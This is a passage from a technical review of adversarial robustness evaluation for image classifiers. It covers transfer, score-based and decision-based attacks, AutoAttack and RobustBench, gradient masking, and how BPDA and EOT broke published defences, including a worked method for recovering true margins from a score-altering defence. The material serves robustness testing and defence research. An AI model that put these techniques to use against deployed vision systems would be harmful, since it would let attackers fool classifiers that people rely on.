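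Attackers rarely need the full gradient. If the stop sign in the linear example has a score of only 0.1, changing about 320 values in the right direction is enough to cause a wrong answer, and the attacker can find each direction with roughly one query. The number of queries depends heavily on how close the image is to a wrong answer. Adversarial training is meant to keep images further away, so that attackers need more queries and gradients are less effective.

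### Working offline

Working on a private copy also frees the attacker from query limits and logs. Mądry and colleagues ran 100,000 attack restarts around individual images. At 20 steps each, that would require two million gradients for a single image, and a service's operator should notice that many requests about one picture.

The attacker can also test each adversarial image on their own copy of the model before using it. If the deployed system processes images exactly as the copy does, an image that fools the copy will fool the system on the first attempt.

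Having all the weights also makes it easier to attack several components together. Suppose a detector gives each image a suspicion score $g(x)$, and the system rejects images with high scores. An attacker with the weights of both networks can search for a permitted δ that makes

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) - \lambda\, g(x+\delta)$$

as large as possible, where λ sets how much weight to give to avoiding detection. One backward pass through both networks shows how each pixel affects the total. Through queries, the attacker may learn only that the system rejected an image, without knowing which pixels caused it.

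### Attacks without the weights

Black-box attacks fall into three families, according to what the attacker can observe.

An attacker can prepare a transfer attack without querying the target. They run PGD or a similar method on a surrogate model and submit the result to the target. They often can't tell in advance whether the two models share enough weaknesses for this to work.

A score-based attack uses the probabilities or other scores that the target returns. Some methods, such as NES and SPSA, estimate the whole gradient by testing random changes to all the pixels together, which takes far fewer queries than testing each pixel separately. Square Attack changes the colour values in a randomly placed square by the full budget and keeps the change if the scores move towards a wrong class, without estimating a gradient. Published tests typically allow 1,000 to 20,000 queries per image.

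In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the final class, so each query gives less information. Early versions needed very many queries, but newer methods need far fewer. *Latent Danger Zone* reports that one of them, RayS, fooled a ResNet-50 on 94% of images from CIFAR-100, a 100-class version of CIFAR-10, using an average of 207 queries.

Attackers can also combine the families. *BlackboxBench* (2023) compares 29 query-based and 30 transfer-based attacks and finds that the best attacks of both query types use a surrogate to suggest a direction and the target's outputs to correct it. *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) claims that its own surrogate-based method succeeds 98% of the time on the same CIFAR-100 network, with an average of 2.19 queries. The figure is self-reported, and *TransferBench* argues that earlier tests of attacks using several surrogates were too optimistic about the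 choice of surrogates and paid too little attention to robust targets.

Against an undefended network, an attacker may not need the weights. In *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a transfer attack called LGV succeeded on about 90% of images against an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50 at ε = 4/255. Black-box attacks are also more likely to suffice when the attacker will accept any wrong class. In *Latent Danger Zone*'s targeted ImageNet tests, RayS and another established attack succeeded less than 13% of the time even after hundreds of queries, although the paper's own method did far better.

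### The same model under both kinds of access

The 2017 comparison is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows how much depends on the surrogate. Mądry and colleagues measured the 64% transfer figure for their CIFAR-10 network with 7 steps of PGD, but the 46% white-box figure with 20. A fair comparison uses 7 steps for both, which gives 64.2% for transfer and 50.0% for white-box, a difference of about 14 percentage points rather than 18.

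That transfer attacker also had an excellent surrogate, a second network with the same architecture and adversarial training as the target. When the surrogate had the same architecture but ordinary training, the target's accuracy was 86.0% under attack, close to its clean accuracy of 87.3%. A stronger attack on the surrogate didn't always transfer better. An attack using a loss function from Carlini and Wagner reduced the target's accuracy to 46.8% when computed with the target's own weights, but only to 78.7% when transferred from the surrogate. FGSM reduced it to 67.0% by transfer. The Carlini and Wagner attack had apparently overfit to details of the surrogate that the target didn't share.

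Dong and colleagues ran a much broader comparison, also dated now, of 15 attacks and 16 models, eight for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet. The table gives robust accuracy for four of the CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255. BIM is PGD without the random start, and NES and NATTACK are score-based attacks with up to 20,000 queries per image. RSE adds random noise inside the network and averages its predictions, and ADP combines several networks trained to make different mistakes.

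| Model | BIM with the weights | BIM by transfer | NES | NATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-56 | 0.0% | 70.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 48.3% | 70.2% | 65.5% | 48.6% |
| RSE | 23.5% | 60.0% | 79.7% | 48.6% |
| ADP | 12.2% | 71.4% | 12.1% | 2.4% |

With 20,000 queries, NATTACK did almost as well against the adversarially trained network as BIM did with the weights. A server that returns scores and allows that many queries would have given this network little protection. Against ADP, NATTACK did better than BIM. Since a white-box attacker can run NATTACK too, the white-box figure for ADP can't be higher than 2.4%. When a black-box attack beats a white-box one, it can be a sign of gradient masking.

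The transfer results look surprisingly good for the ordinary network, which kept 70.3%. Dong and colleagues attacked it using an adversarially trained surrogate, which Djilani and colleagues later showed can be a poor choice against an ordinary target. In their ImageNet tests, robust surrogates lowered attack success against an ordinary ResNet-50 by 35 percentage points on average, compared with ordinary surrogates, but raised it by about 6 points against robust targets. They also found that robust networks' gradients agree more with each other's than with those of ordinary networks. An attacker who knows or guesses what type of training the owner used can therefore pick a better surrogate.

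*RobustBlack*, revised in 2026, also gives a more current comparison of access levels. The next table shows each attack's success rate, the share of 5,000 ImageNet images on which it changed the classifier's answer. Both targets had adversarial training. The ResNet-50 is an older model, and Swin-L, a much larger network, was the most robust of the nine that Djilani and colleagues tested. The budget is ε = 4/255, and the surrogates are ordinary networks.

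| Attack | What it uses | ResNet-50 | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | The weights | 43.84% | 25.98% |
| Square Attack | Scores, up to 1,000 queries | 16.05% | 8.65% |
| SignFlip | Final class, up to 1,000 queries | 4.29% | 1.65% |
| BASES | Ten surrogates and a few queries | 2.83% | 1.26% |
| LGV | One surrogate, no queries | 2.92% | 1.03% |

With the weights, AutoAttack succeeded almost three times as often as the best black-box attack in the table. LGV fooled the undefended ResNet-50 on about 90% of images but had little success against robust models. Some of the gap between AutoAttack and the black-box attacks comes from differences in method and computing effort, since AutoAttack is a set of four attacks that includes Square Attack. A better surrogate also narrows the gap. Including a robust network among the surrogates raised BASES's success rate on Swin-L from 1.26% to 12.55%.

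These results seem to conflict with those for NATTACK, which matched a white-box attack without the weights. The difference is probably due to the number of queries relative to the size of the image. NATTACK could make more than six queries per pixel value on CIFAR-10, while 1,000 queries on a 224 × 224 photograph is fewer than one per hundred pixel values. Black-box figures from ImageNet tests therefore depend on the test's query limit, and an owner who relies on such a figure has to enforce a similar limit in the deployed system.

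White-box and black-box tests usually rank defences in a similar order, but Djilani and colleagues found an exception. An ensemble of a robust network and an ordinary one ranked second against AutoAttack, yet a simple transfer attack fooled it on 2.03% of images, compared with 1.68% for the much weaker ResNet-50. They attribute this to the ensemble's ordinary network, which examples made on ordinary surrogates exploit. The rates are low, but a white-box ranking alone would not have revealed the weakness.

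### Defences that only hinder querying

Some defences try to make the answers to queries less useful to an attacker without making the classifier more robust. They may add noise to the image or the network, alter the scores, or look for suspicious sequences of queries. Researchers still propose such defences, as in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026).

*Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) alters the classifier's scores and is designed to counter score-based attacks. In these attacks, the attacker repeatedly changes the image and keeps changes that lower the margin, which is the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class. The attack succeeds when the margin falls below zero. The defence changes the top score so that the attacker sees a false margin, but it keeps the predicted class the same.

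To do this, it divides the possible margins into intervals of length τ. If the true margin is a distance $r$ above the bottom $m$ of its interval, the defence reports one of two values:

$$m + h\tau + (1-h)\,r \qquad \text{or} \qquad m + h\tau - h\,r$$

The first value falls as the true margin falls, but the second rises. Which one the attacker sees depends on $r$, and the choice alternates from one very narrow band to the next. With the published settings (τ = 6 and $h$ = 0.3), a true margin of 5.0 appears as 0.3, and a true margin of 4.0 appears as 0.6. An attacker who has reached 5.0 and then finds a better image at 4.0 will discard it because its reported margin is higher.

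Fu and colleagues tested the defence on 1,000 ImageNet images that the undefended networks classified correctly, using Square Attack with 2,500 queries and ε = 0.05. An undefended WideResNet-50 kept 1.6% accuracy, and the defended one kept 72.3%. Of the three tactics they tried for getting around the defence, simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts an apparently worse image, lowered accuracy the most, to 60.9%. Accuracy with AAA-linear, an earlier defence of the same kind, fell from 73.4% to 22.2% when the attacker switched between lowering and raising the reported margin.

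The 60.9% figure is weaker evidence for the defence than it seems, because the annealing tactic is weak in general. It left even the undefended network at 58.1%. The formulas also suggest a better attack that isn't among the four in the paper's main experiments. It requires knowing τ and $h$, but not the network's weights. Within the lowest interval, reported margins below 1.8 always come from the second formula and those above 1.8 from the first, and the same division holds in every other interval. The attacker can therefore calculate the true margin from the reported one. For example, a reported 0.3 gives (1.8 − 0.3)/0.3 = 5.0. The attacker could then run the standard attack on the recovered margins, although heavy rounding of the scores might interfere.

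Fu and colleagues state that the defence neither helps nor harms against an attacker who sees only the final class, because it doesn't change any predicted class.

For the same reason, this defense stops helping once the attacker has the weights. The attacker runs the network without the module that alters the scores, computes the true gradient and uses PGD. Any image that fools the bare network also fools the defended system, because both output the same class. The two therefore have the same white-box robust accuracy, which is likely to be near zero for a network with ordinary training, as it was for the ordinary ResNet-56 that Dong and colleagues tested.

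Noise inside the network is somewhat harder to defeat, because the attacker can't remove it from the deployed system. But an attacker with the weights can average the gradient over many random draws. RSE kept 79.7% against NES but only 23.5% against an attack that did this. Either kind of defence can count as protection against querying when the model runs on a server, but the owner should measure white-box robustness with an attack that bypasses the altered scores and averages over the noise.

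## Running the standard tests and recognising a misleading result

A tester who has the weights still has to choose an attack, a loss function, a step size and a number of steps, and poor choices make the classifier look more robust than it is. AutoAttack removes most of these choices. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes how it combines four attacks whose settings stay the same for every classifier. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published classifiers that use no randomness, and for all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the "minimal test" for a new defence, and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

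### The four attacks in AutoAttack

APGD-CE is PGD with a step size that adjusts itself. The first steps have size 2ε, enough to cross the whole permitted range. After 22 of its 100 steps, the attack counts how many of those steps raised the loss. If fewer than three quarters did, or if progress has stalled, it halves the step size and returns to the best image so far. It then repeats this check at shorter intervals.

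The "CE" stands for cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which is −log $p_y$ for a true class with probability $p_y$. This loss has a weakness. Writing $z_i$ for the logit of class $i$, its gradient is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i$$

Suppose a network has three classes with logits 10, 6 and 2, and the first class is correct. Then $p_y$ is about 0.98 and the gradient is usable. If the developer multiplies every logit by 100, the predicted class for each image stays the same, but $p_y$ rounds to exactly 1 and the other probabilities to 0. Every term in the gradient is then 0, so PGD doesn't change the image.

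APGD-DLR uses the same steps with a loss that doesn't have this problem, the difference of logits ratio:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. In the example, the loss is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5 both before and after the multiplication. AutoAttack runs a targeted version of this loss against nine wrong classes in turn and counts a success if any of the nine attacks works. A single targeted attack is harder than an untargeted one, but nine attempts at different classes usually find more errors. On one CIFAR-10 network, the targeted version reduced accuracy to 35.93% and the untargeted version to 48.41%.

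FAB searches for the smallest change that causes an error, whereas the APGD attacks search for the highest loss within the budget. FAB also targets nine classes. It uses gradients of the logits, and Croce and Hein report that it works on some networks whose gradients mislead other attacks.

The last of the four is Square Attack, a black-box attack that changes randomly placed squares, with a limit of 5,000 queries per image. It's included because a defence that spoils the gradient can make the other three attacks fail together. Square Attack needs only the model's scores, so a bad gradient doesn't affect it.

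The next table gives robust accuracy for four CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255 (rounded to 0.031 for two of them). The networks are the adversarially trained one from Mądry et al. and three later defences, from Atzmon et al., Xiao et al. and Pang et al.

| Network | Clean | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Developers' figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
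| Atzmon | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| Xiao | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
| Pang | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |

On the network from Mądry and colleagues, the three white-box attacks give accuracies within half a point of each other. On the others, at least one attack fails almost completely. FAB didn't fool Xiao's network on a single extra image, and APGD-CE left 89.48% accuracy on a network that two other attacks reduced to zero. APGD-DLR was the most dependable attack, never more than 12 points behind the best one across all 49 networks, while APGD-CE was up to 89 points behind.

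### Combining results image by image

The "all four" figures are often lower than any single attack's figure because different attacks fool the classifier on different images. Suppose the classifier gets 100 images right when they are not attacked. Attack A fools it on 40 of them and attack B on 35. Both attacks fool it on 20 images, only A on another 20, and only B on another 15. Robust accuracy is 60% against A alone, the stronger attack, but 45% against the two together, because at least one of them fools the classifier on 55 images.

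The separate totals aren't enough to work this out. If B had succeeded only on images that A also fooled, robust accuracy would be 60%, and if the two sets had no image in common, it would be 25%. The tester therefore needs a record of each attack's result on each image. Let $c_a(x)$ be 1 if the classifier still gets image $x$ right after attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. For $N$ images, the correct figure is

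$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \min_a\, c_a(x) \qquad \text{and not} \qquad \min_a\, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} c_a(x)$$

The attacker needs only one attack to work on a given image and can choose a different one for the next. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting a combined accuracy that counts an image as robust only if every attack fails on it, though they note that accuracy under the strongest single attack is often close to the combined figure. A report that lists attacks in separate columns, with no combined column, probably overstates robustness.

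### How RobustBench uses AutoAttack

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. For ℓ∞ changes, the leaderboard uses ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 on ImageNet. Developers submit a trained network, and the maintainers run AutoAttack on it. AutoAttack's four attacks run in sequence, each only on the images for which the earlier ones failed. This saves computing time and gives the image-by-image result directly.

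The leaderboard accepts only classifiers that meet three restrictions, as the paper set them out in 2021:

- **The gradient must not be zero in general.** This excludes defences that round the input to a few levels, for example. Three of AutoAttack's four attacks would be useless against them, and Croce and colleagues consider black-box attacks weaker on the whole.
- **The network must give the same output each time it sees the same image.** This excludes defences that add random noise. Noise makes the gradient unreliable, and it also makes robust accuracy harder to define.
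- **The network must not run an optimisation procedure when it classifies an image.** Computing gradients through such a procedure is very difficult or extremely expensive.

Robust accuracy is hard to define for randomised classifiers. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found that one randomised defence misclassified unaltered MNIST images 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could submit the same clean image until the defence made a mistake. At 5% per attempt, at least one of 50 attempts would succeed with a probability of about 92%, but a test that submits each image once would miss this.

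The excluded defences may still be useful. Croce and colleagues argue that uncertified defences of these kinds often only make gradient attacks harder. They say they know of no standard test that works reliably on such defences, and would relax the restrictions if someone developed one.

If anyone finds a stronger attack on a listed network, RobustBench keeps the AutoAttack figure and records the lower accuracy in another column, "best known robust accuracy". The leading CIFAR-10 entry in the 2021 paper had an AutoAttack accuracy of 66.58% and a best known accuracy of 66.56%. The "best known" figure is the better one to use, since both describe the same network and budget.

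AutoAttack also prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level the white-box attacks reached. At the time of the 2021 paper, only Xiao's network had triggered it. The maintainers reran Square Attack on that network with 30 random starts, and accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

### Three forms of gradient masking

Xiao's network is an example of gradient masking, in which the gradient doesn't lead an attack to existing adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues distinguish three forms of gradient masking caused by a defence's design.

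A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, because of an operation such as JPEG's rounding or because of numerical errors. The clearest signs are a gradient of exactly zero or an error when computing it. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues examined took the exponential of each output and then the logarithm. These operations cancel out mathematically, but on a computer they made the gradient unstable, and the defence failed against attack once they were removed.

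A shattered gradient can also look normal. Xiao's defence, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the image changes which outputs are largest, so the loss jumps. Tramèr and colleagues plotted these jumps for image changes of at most 0.1% of the pixel range. The gradient was correct at each point but useless for predicting the loss a short distance away.

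Random gradients, which Athalye and colleagues call stochastic, come from defences that randomly alter the image or the network. Each run gives a different gradient, so a single run gives a poor estimate of the average. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, suggest measuring the loss at 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 from the image. If these losses differ from the original loss by 10% or more on average, the gradient is probably unreliable. This test detects both randomness and jumps like those in Xiao's network. The tester can tell them apart by submitting the same image twice, since only a random defence gives different scores.

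Vanishing and exploding gradients are common in defences that run a network repeatedly, feeding each output back in as the next input. The backward pass then multiplies a long chain of matrices. If each of 100 stages halves the gradient, it shrinks by a factor of about $10^{30}$, and if each doubles it, it grows by the same factor. Gradients that are extremely small or large, or that contain many zeros, are signs of this problem. A very confident network can produce such gradients without any repetition, as in the example with the multiplied logits. For Atzmon's network, Croce and Hein found that almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero, and that dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make PGD much more effective.

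Attackers can get around all three forms of gradient masking, for example by averaging gradients over random draws or replacing a non-differentiable operation with a smooth approximation, so masking gives little lasting protection.

### Checking a result

Pintor and colleagues recommend looking for missing and unstable gradients on a small sample of images first, to avoid wasting computing time on the full attack. A tester can then apply four checks. The order matters because an attack that hasn't finished its search may fail the later ones for that reason alone.

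The tester begins by doubling the number of steps and adding random restarts. Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks at ε = 8/255 generally need up to 100 steps on CIFAR-10 or 1,000 on ImageNet, and that ten starting points have worked well. If accuracy drops noticeably, the original attack stopped too early and overstated the model's accuracy. The tester should then keep doubling the steps until accuracy stops falling. Pintor and colleagues mention two published defences whose developers had used only 7 and 10 steps of PGD. But a stable figure doesn't prove that the attack is good. When Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps with various fixed step sizes, the loss usually levelled off below what APGD reached, and in such cases more steps don't help.

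Next, the tester raises the budget to values where the correct result is known in advance. At ε = 0.5 on the 0–1 scale, an attacker can turn every image the same plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing, which is about 10% for ten equally common classes. At ε = 1, the attacker can replace the image with any other, so accuracy must reach zero. If it doesn't, the attack is missing adversarial examples that must exist, and the accuracy measured at the smaller budget isn't a reliable measure of robustness either.

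Even a weak attack can easily pass this check. Suppose an attack on the linear stop-sign classifier, where the score is 0.4, moves 60% of the pixel values in the right direction and the rest in the wrong direction. At ε = 8/255 it lowers the score by only 0.19 and fails, although the best attack lowers it by 0.96 and succeeds. At ε = 1, with mid-grey pixels, the same weak attack lowers the score by about 3. It therefore passes the check despite missing an adversarial example at ε = 8/255, the budget that matters.

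The tester then compares the white-box attacks with a black-box one, overall and image by image. If the black-box attack does clearly better, as NATTACK did against ADP, the gradients are probably misleading or the white-box attack is badly tuned. Other signs of these problems are a one-step attack beating PGD, and random sampling finding adversarial examples that PGD missed. Athalye and colleagues suggest sampling at least 100,000 points per image.

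If a black-box attack beats the white-box attacks, the white-box accuracy figure is too high, but the defence may still be useful. In Croce and Hein's tests, Square Attack, which is black-box, beat each of the white-box attacks on eight of nine MNIST networks. One of the eight was the adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues, which still kept 88.50% accuracy against all four attacks. A stronger result from the white-box attacks means little if the defence also disrupts black-box attacks, as random defences tend to. On a randomised network by Wang and colleagues, Square Attack left 78.61% accuracy, while APGD-CE with gradients averaged over 20 runs left 48.81%. Both that white-box figure and the 51.48% reported by the developers were too high, since AutoAttack as a whole left 45.56%.

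Finally, the tester plots the loss after each step for a few individual images. In an attack that raises the loss, the curve should mostly climb and then level off. A curve that is flat from the start suggests a zero gradient, and one still climbing at the end means the attack needs more steps. Pintor and colleagues treat an attack as unfinished if the best loss so far changes by 1% or more of its total range in the last ten steps. If the curve jumps up and down, the step size may be too large or the gradient unreliable. Tramèr and colleagues saw such jumps when they ran 400 steps of PGD on a k-winners-take-all network, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance.

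Recording every step also exposes a bug that Pintor and colleagues found in the PGD code of four widely used attack libraries. The code returned the last image even when an earlier one had fooled the classifier, so a tester would record a successful attack as a failure.

A smooth curve doesn't guarantee that the attack is strong, because the loss may be a poor measure of success. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defence with one detector per class, in which the class with the highest detector score wins. The developers' attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes, but it could do so by raising every score equally, which would improve the loss without changing the answer. With a loss that compared the target's score with the others, robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%. The four checks might all have missed this mistake, which Tramèr and colleagues found by reading the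 formula.

### Whether a fixed test can be enough

Croce and colleagues say that AutoAttack accurately estimates robustness for most networks that meet their restrictions, without an adaptive attack designed for each one. They still invite adaptive attacks, particularly when the warning appears. Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". They examined 13 defences and lowered the accuracy of every one, although the developers had already tested nearly all of them with their own adaptive attacks. AutoAttack had also been tried on four of the 13, and it only partly succeeded against two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. It can't be applied directly to many of the others, such as those that detect and reject suspicious images.

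Much of this evidence concerns different defences. RobustBench excludes many of the designs that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, and its best entries in 2021 were variants of adversarial training. Different strong attacks tend to give similar results on such networks. On the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues, the best attack in the 2021 paper was 0.03 points ahead of the next. This is good evidence that AutoAttack comes close to what current methods can find, though attacks that rely on similar gradients could all miss the same adversarial examples.

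The disagreement is about new defences that meet the restrictions but still mislead the test. One example is the k-winners-take-all defence, which did trigger the warning. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of Xiao's network to 18.50%, and the extra restarts reduced it to 7.40%. Tramèr and colleagues designed an attack for this defence that reduced accuracy to 0.16%. They may have used a different network, because the developers claimed 50.0% accuracy for the network they attacked and 52.4% for the one AutoAttack was run on.

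The warning works only if Square Attack succeeds where the gradient attacks fail. A developer could probably prevent that by taking a network with masked gradients and adding a module that alters its scores, like the one in *Dashed Line Defense*. Tramèr and colleagues argue informally that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. Developers can do this by accident if they keep adjusting a defence until its AutoAttack figure improves, because they may be selecting for whatever makes AutoAttack fail.

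Newer tools automate parts of the work. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a program that assembles a set of attacks from AutoAttack's components. This improves the selection of attacks but doesn't analyse the defence. Pintor and colleagues automate the detection of known failures, and their checks suggested that the claims for six models from a widely used benchmark might be unreliable. They say that rewriting the loss for a particular defence is hard to automate, and that a stronger attack may exist even when none of their indicators is triggered.

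In *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026) summarises recent evidence that fixed tests miss weaknesses. Talluri reports that an attack by Guo and colleagues did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences, and that Li and colleagues found gradient masking in networks trained with certain settings of TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training. The second result matters more here because TRADES networks normally meet RobustBench's restrictions. But Talluri doesn't say how much better Guo and colleagues' attack did, and the summary isn't always accurate. It says that AutoAttack found overestimates of more than 10 points in most cases, but Croce and Hein counted 13 out of 49.

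The AutoAttack figure seems a reasonable estimate for an adversarially trained network of ordinary design that passes the four checks. If the developer has added a component meant to resist attacks, the figure is only an upper limit, even if the network meets all three restrictions. In that case, the developer should also show the results of an attack aimed at that component.

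## Designing an attack for one particular defence

To get below the upper limit that AutoAttack gives for such a classifier's robust accuracy, an evaluator has to design an attack for the added component. Tramèr and colleagues described in detail how they did this for thirteen defences, including their failed attempts, because earlier papers had mostly shown only the final attack. Evaluators still work in much the same way, although those defences are now of historical interest.

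Adaptive tests by a defence's own developers were still fairly new in 2020, since only about a third of defences had one in 2018 and almost none did in 2017. Many of these tests reused an attack built for an older defence without changing it to fit the new one.

### Finding what the defence relies on

Tramèr and colleagues start with the paper that describes the defence and list reasons why it might fail. Then they read the source code, which they often find more useful than the theory. One of the thirteen defences they studied used three networks, four scoring terms, random sampling and a detector. They guessed that the four terms weren't equally important and that attacking one might be enough.

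It helps to state in one sentence what must be true for the defence to work. For example, a detector by Roth and colleagues works only if random noise changes the classifier's logits more for adversarial images than for ordinary ones. The detector adds noise to an image and rejects it if the gaps between the top logit and the others change too much. Roth and colleagues reported that it caught 71.4% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

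Tramèr and colleagues noticed that standard attacks produce unusual images. PGD keeps raising the loss after the classifier is already wrong, so the network ends up far more confident in the wrong class than it normally is in the right one. Attacks that minimise the change to the image stop just past the border between two classes, where a little noise changes the predicted class again. An image classified with normal confidence and normal stability under noise should get past the detector.

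They therefore changed the loss. They took an unaltered image $x_t$ from another class and searched within the budget for an $x'$ that gave almost the same logits $z$:

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon}\; \|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

The resulting images always fooled the classifier. The detector caught 17% of them when it used one kind of noise and 10% when it used ten kinds. When the attack also averaged this loss over random noise, the detector caught none. The detector's developers had also tried averaging over noise, but they used the usual loss, which still produced overconfident images.

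In general, a higher loss should mean a more successful attack on the whole system, including any detector. Tramèr and colleagues also make an attack more complex only when a simpler version has failed, since it's easier to see why a simple attack isn't working. For all thirteen defences, their attack was simpler than the developers' own.

### Approximating the backward pass

Many defences apply a function $g$ to the image before the classifier $f$ receives it. The chain rule gives the gradient of the combined system:

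$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) = J_g(x)^{\top}\; \nabla_u f(u)\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

Here $J_g$ is the matrix of rates at which each output of $g$ changes with each pixel value. If $g$ rounds the pixel values, a tiny change to the image normally doesn't affect the rounded values, so all the rates are zero and PGD leaves the image unchanged.

Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for this problem in 2018. The attacker runs the real $g$ on the forward pass but replaces it on the backward pass with a smooth function $\hat g$ that behaves similarly:

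$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx J_{\hat g}(x)^{\top}\; \nabla_u f(u)\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

A defence that cleans up images usually returns something close to its input, so its simplest approximation is $\hat g(x) = x$. The Jacobian of $\hat g$ is then the identity matrix, so the attacker just uses the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image.

Suppose someone protects the linear stop-sign classifier by rounding every pixel value to the nearest tenth. At ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, an attacker can lower a value of 0.47 to 0.439. The first rounds to 0.5 and the second to 0.4, so the defence triples the change. If the attacker lowers 0.52 to 0.489, both values round to 0.5 and the change disappears. If pixel values are evenly spread, about 31% cross a rounding threshold and each of those moves by 0.1, so the total shift in the score is still about 0.96, the same as without the defence. BPDA finds this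 attack because its approximate gradient has the correct sign for every pixel.

The attacker has to keep the real $g$ on the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation on both the forward and backward passes, the attack either failed completely or became many times weaker. Even with the real forward pass, each step is slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more steps than ordinary PGD.

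The choice of $\hat g$ also matters. In the JPEG tests by Räber and colleagues, one BPDA attack treated compression as if it changed nothing, and another used a network trained to imitate JPEG. Only the second brought accuracy close to zero.

### Averaging over randomness

A defence that transforms each image at random gives a different gradient on every run. Expectation over transformation (EOT) attacks the average loss over the possible transformations $t$, which the attacker estimates from $n$ random draws:

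$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[L(f(t(x)), y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\nabla_x L(f(t(x)), y)\right] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(f(t_i(x)), y)$$

The random error in the average of $n$ draws shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Using 100 draws instead of one therefore reduces the error by a factor of ten, but each step takes 100 times as much computation.

A 2018 defence by Xie and colleagues enlarged each 299-pixel-wide image to a random width of up to 330 pixels and placed it at random in a 331-pixel frame, which allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. Xie and colleagues tested an attack on a small fixed set of these combinations and dismissed an attack on a larger set as "computationally *impossible*". Expectation over transformation (EOT) doesn't need to try every combination, because it can draw a new sample at every step. Athalye and colleagues used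 it to reduce accuracy from 32.8% to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

### The nine defences of 2018

The study by Athalye and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows how much the two techniques changed the results. The table lists the defences for which the study reports figures from both before and after. The budgets are 0.031 in the ℓ∞ norm, except for the image transformations, which use the ℓ2 norm.

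| Defence | Technique | Developers' figure | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | BPDA | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | BPDA | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations, strongest version | BPDA and EOT | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | EOT | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | BPDA | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000, since it exceeds the first six levels. The row doesn't change smoothly with the pixel value, so Athalye and colleagues replaced each entry on the backward pass with the amount by which the value exceeds that level. For the third level, 0.3, this amount is 0.66 − 0.3 = 0.36, and it rises steadily as the pixel gets brighter.

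Under a stronger attack, the combination of thermometer encoding and adversarial training kept only 30% accuracy, well below the 47% that adversarial training kept without the encoding. The developers had trained the network on examples from a weaker attack, and it hadn't learned to resist the stronger one. Their own tests had suggested that their white-box attack was weak, because it left accuracy at 80% while examples transferred from another network reduced it to 67%.

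PixelDefend uses a generative model to replace each image with a more probable one nearby. Its developers considered attacks on the whole system impractical because the gradient would vanish in the long computation. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) skips that computation on the backward pass. Stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off parts of the network, was originally tested only against a one-step attack. An attack that averaged ten gradients at each step reduced the network's accuracy to zero.

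Athalye and colleagues partly broke Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the closest one that a generator network can produce. They first found adversarial examples among the generator's own images, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. But the real defence searches imperfectly for the closest image, and this often made the attack fail. They then used BPDA and succeeded on 45% of images.

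They couldn't refute the claims for the two defences based on adversarial training. One of these had a claimed accuracy of only 16% at the smaller budget of 0.015, and accuracy under their attack was 15%. The ninth entry was a method for detecting adversarial examples, which its developers hadn't intended as a defence. Accuracy with this method fell to 5%.

### A special gradient for k-winners-take-all

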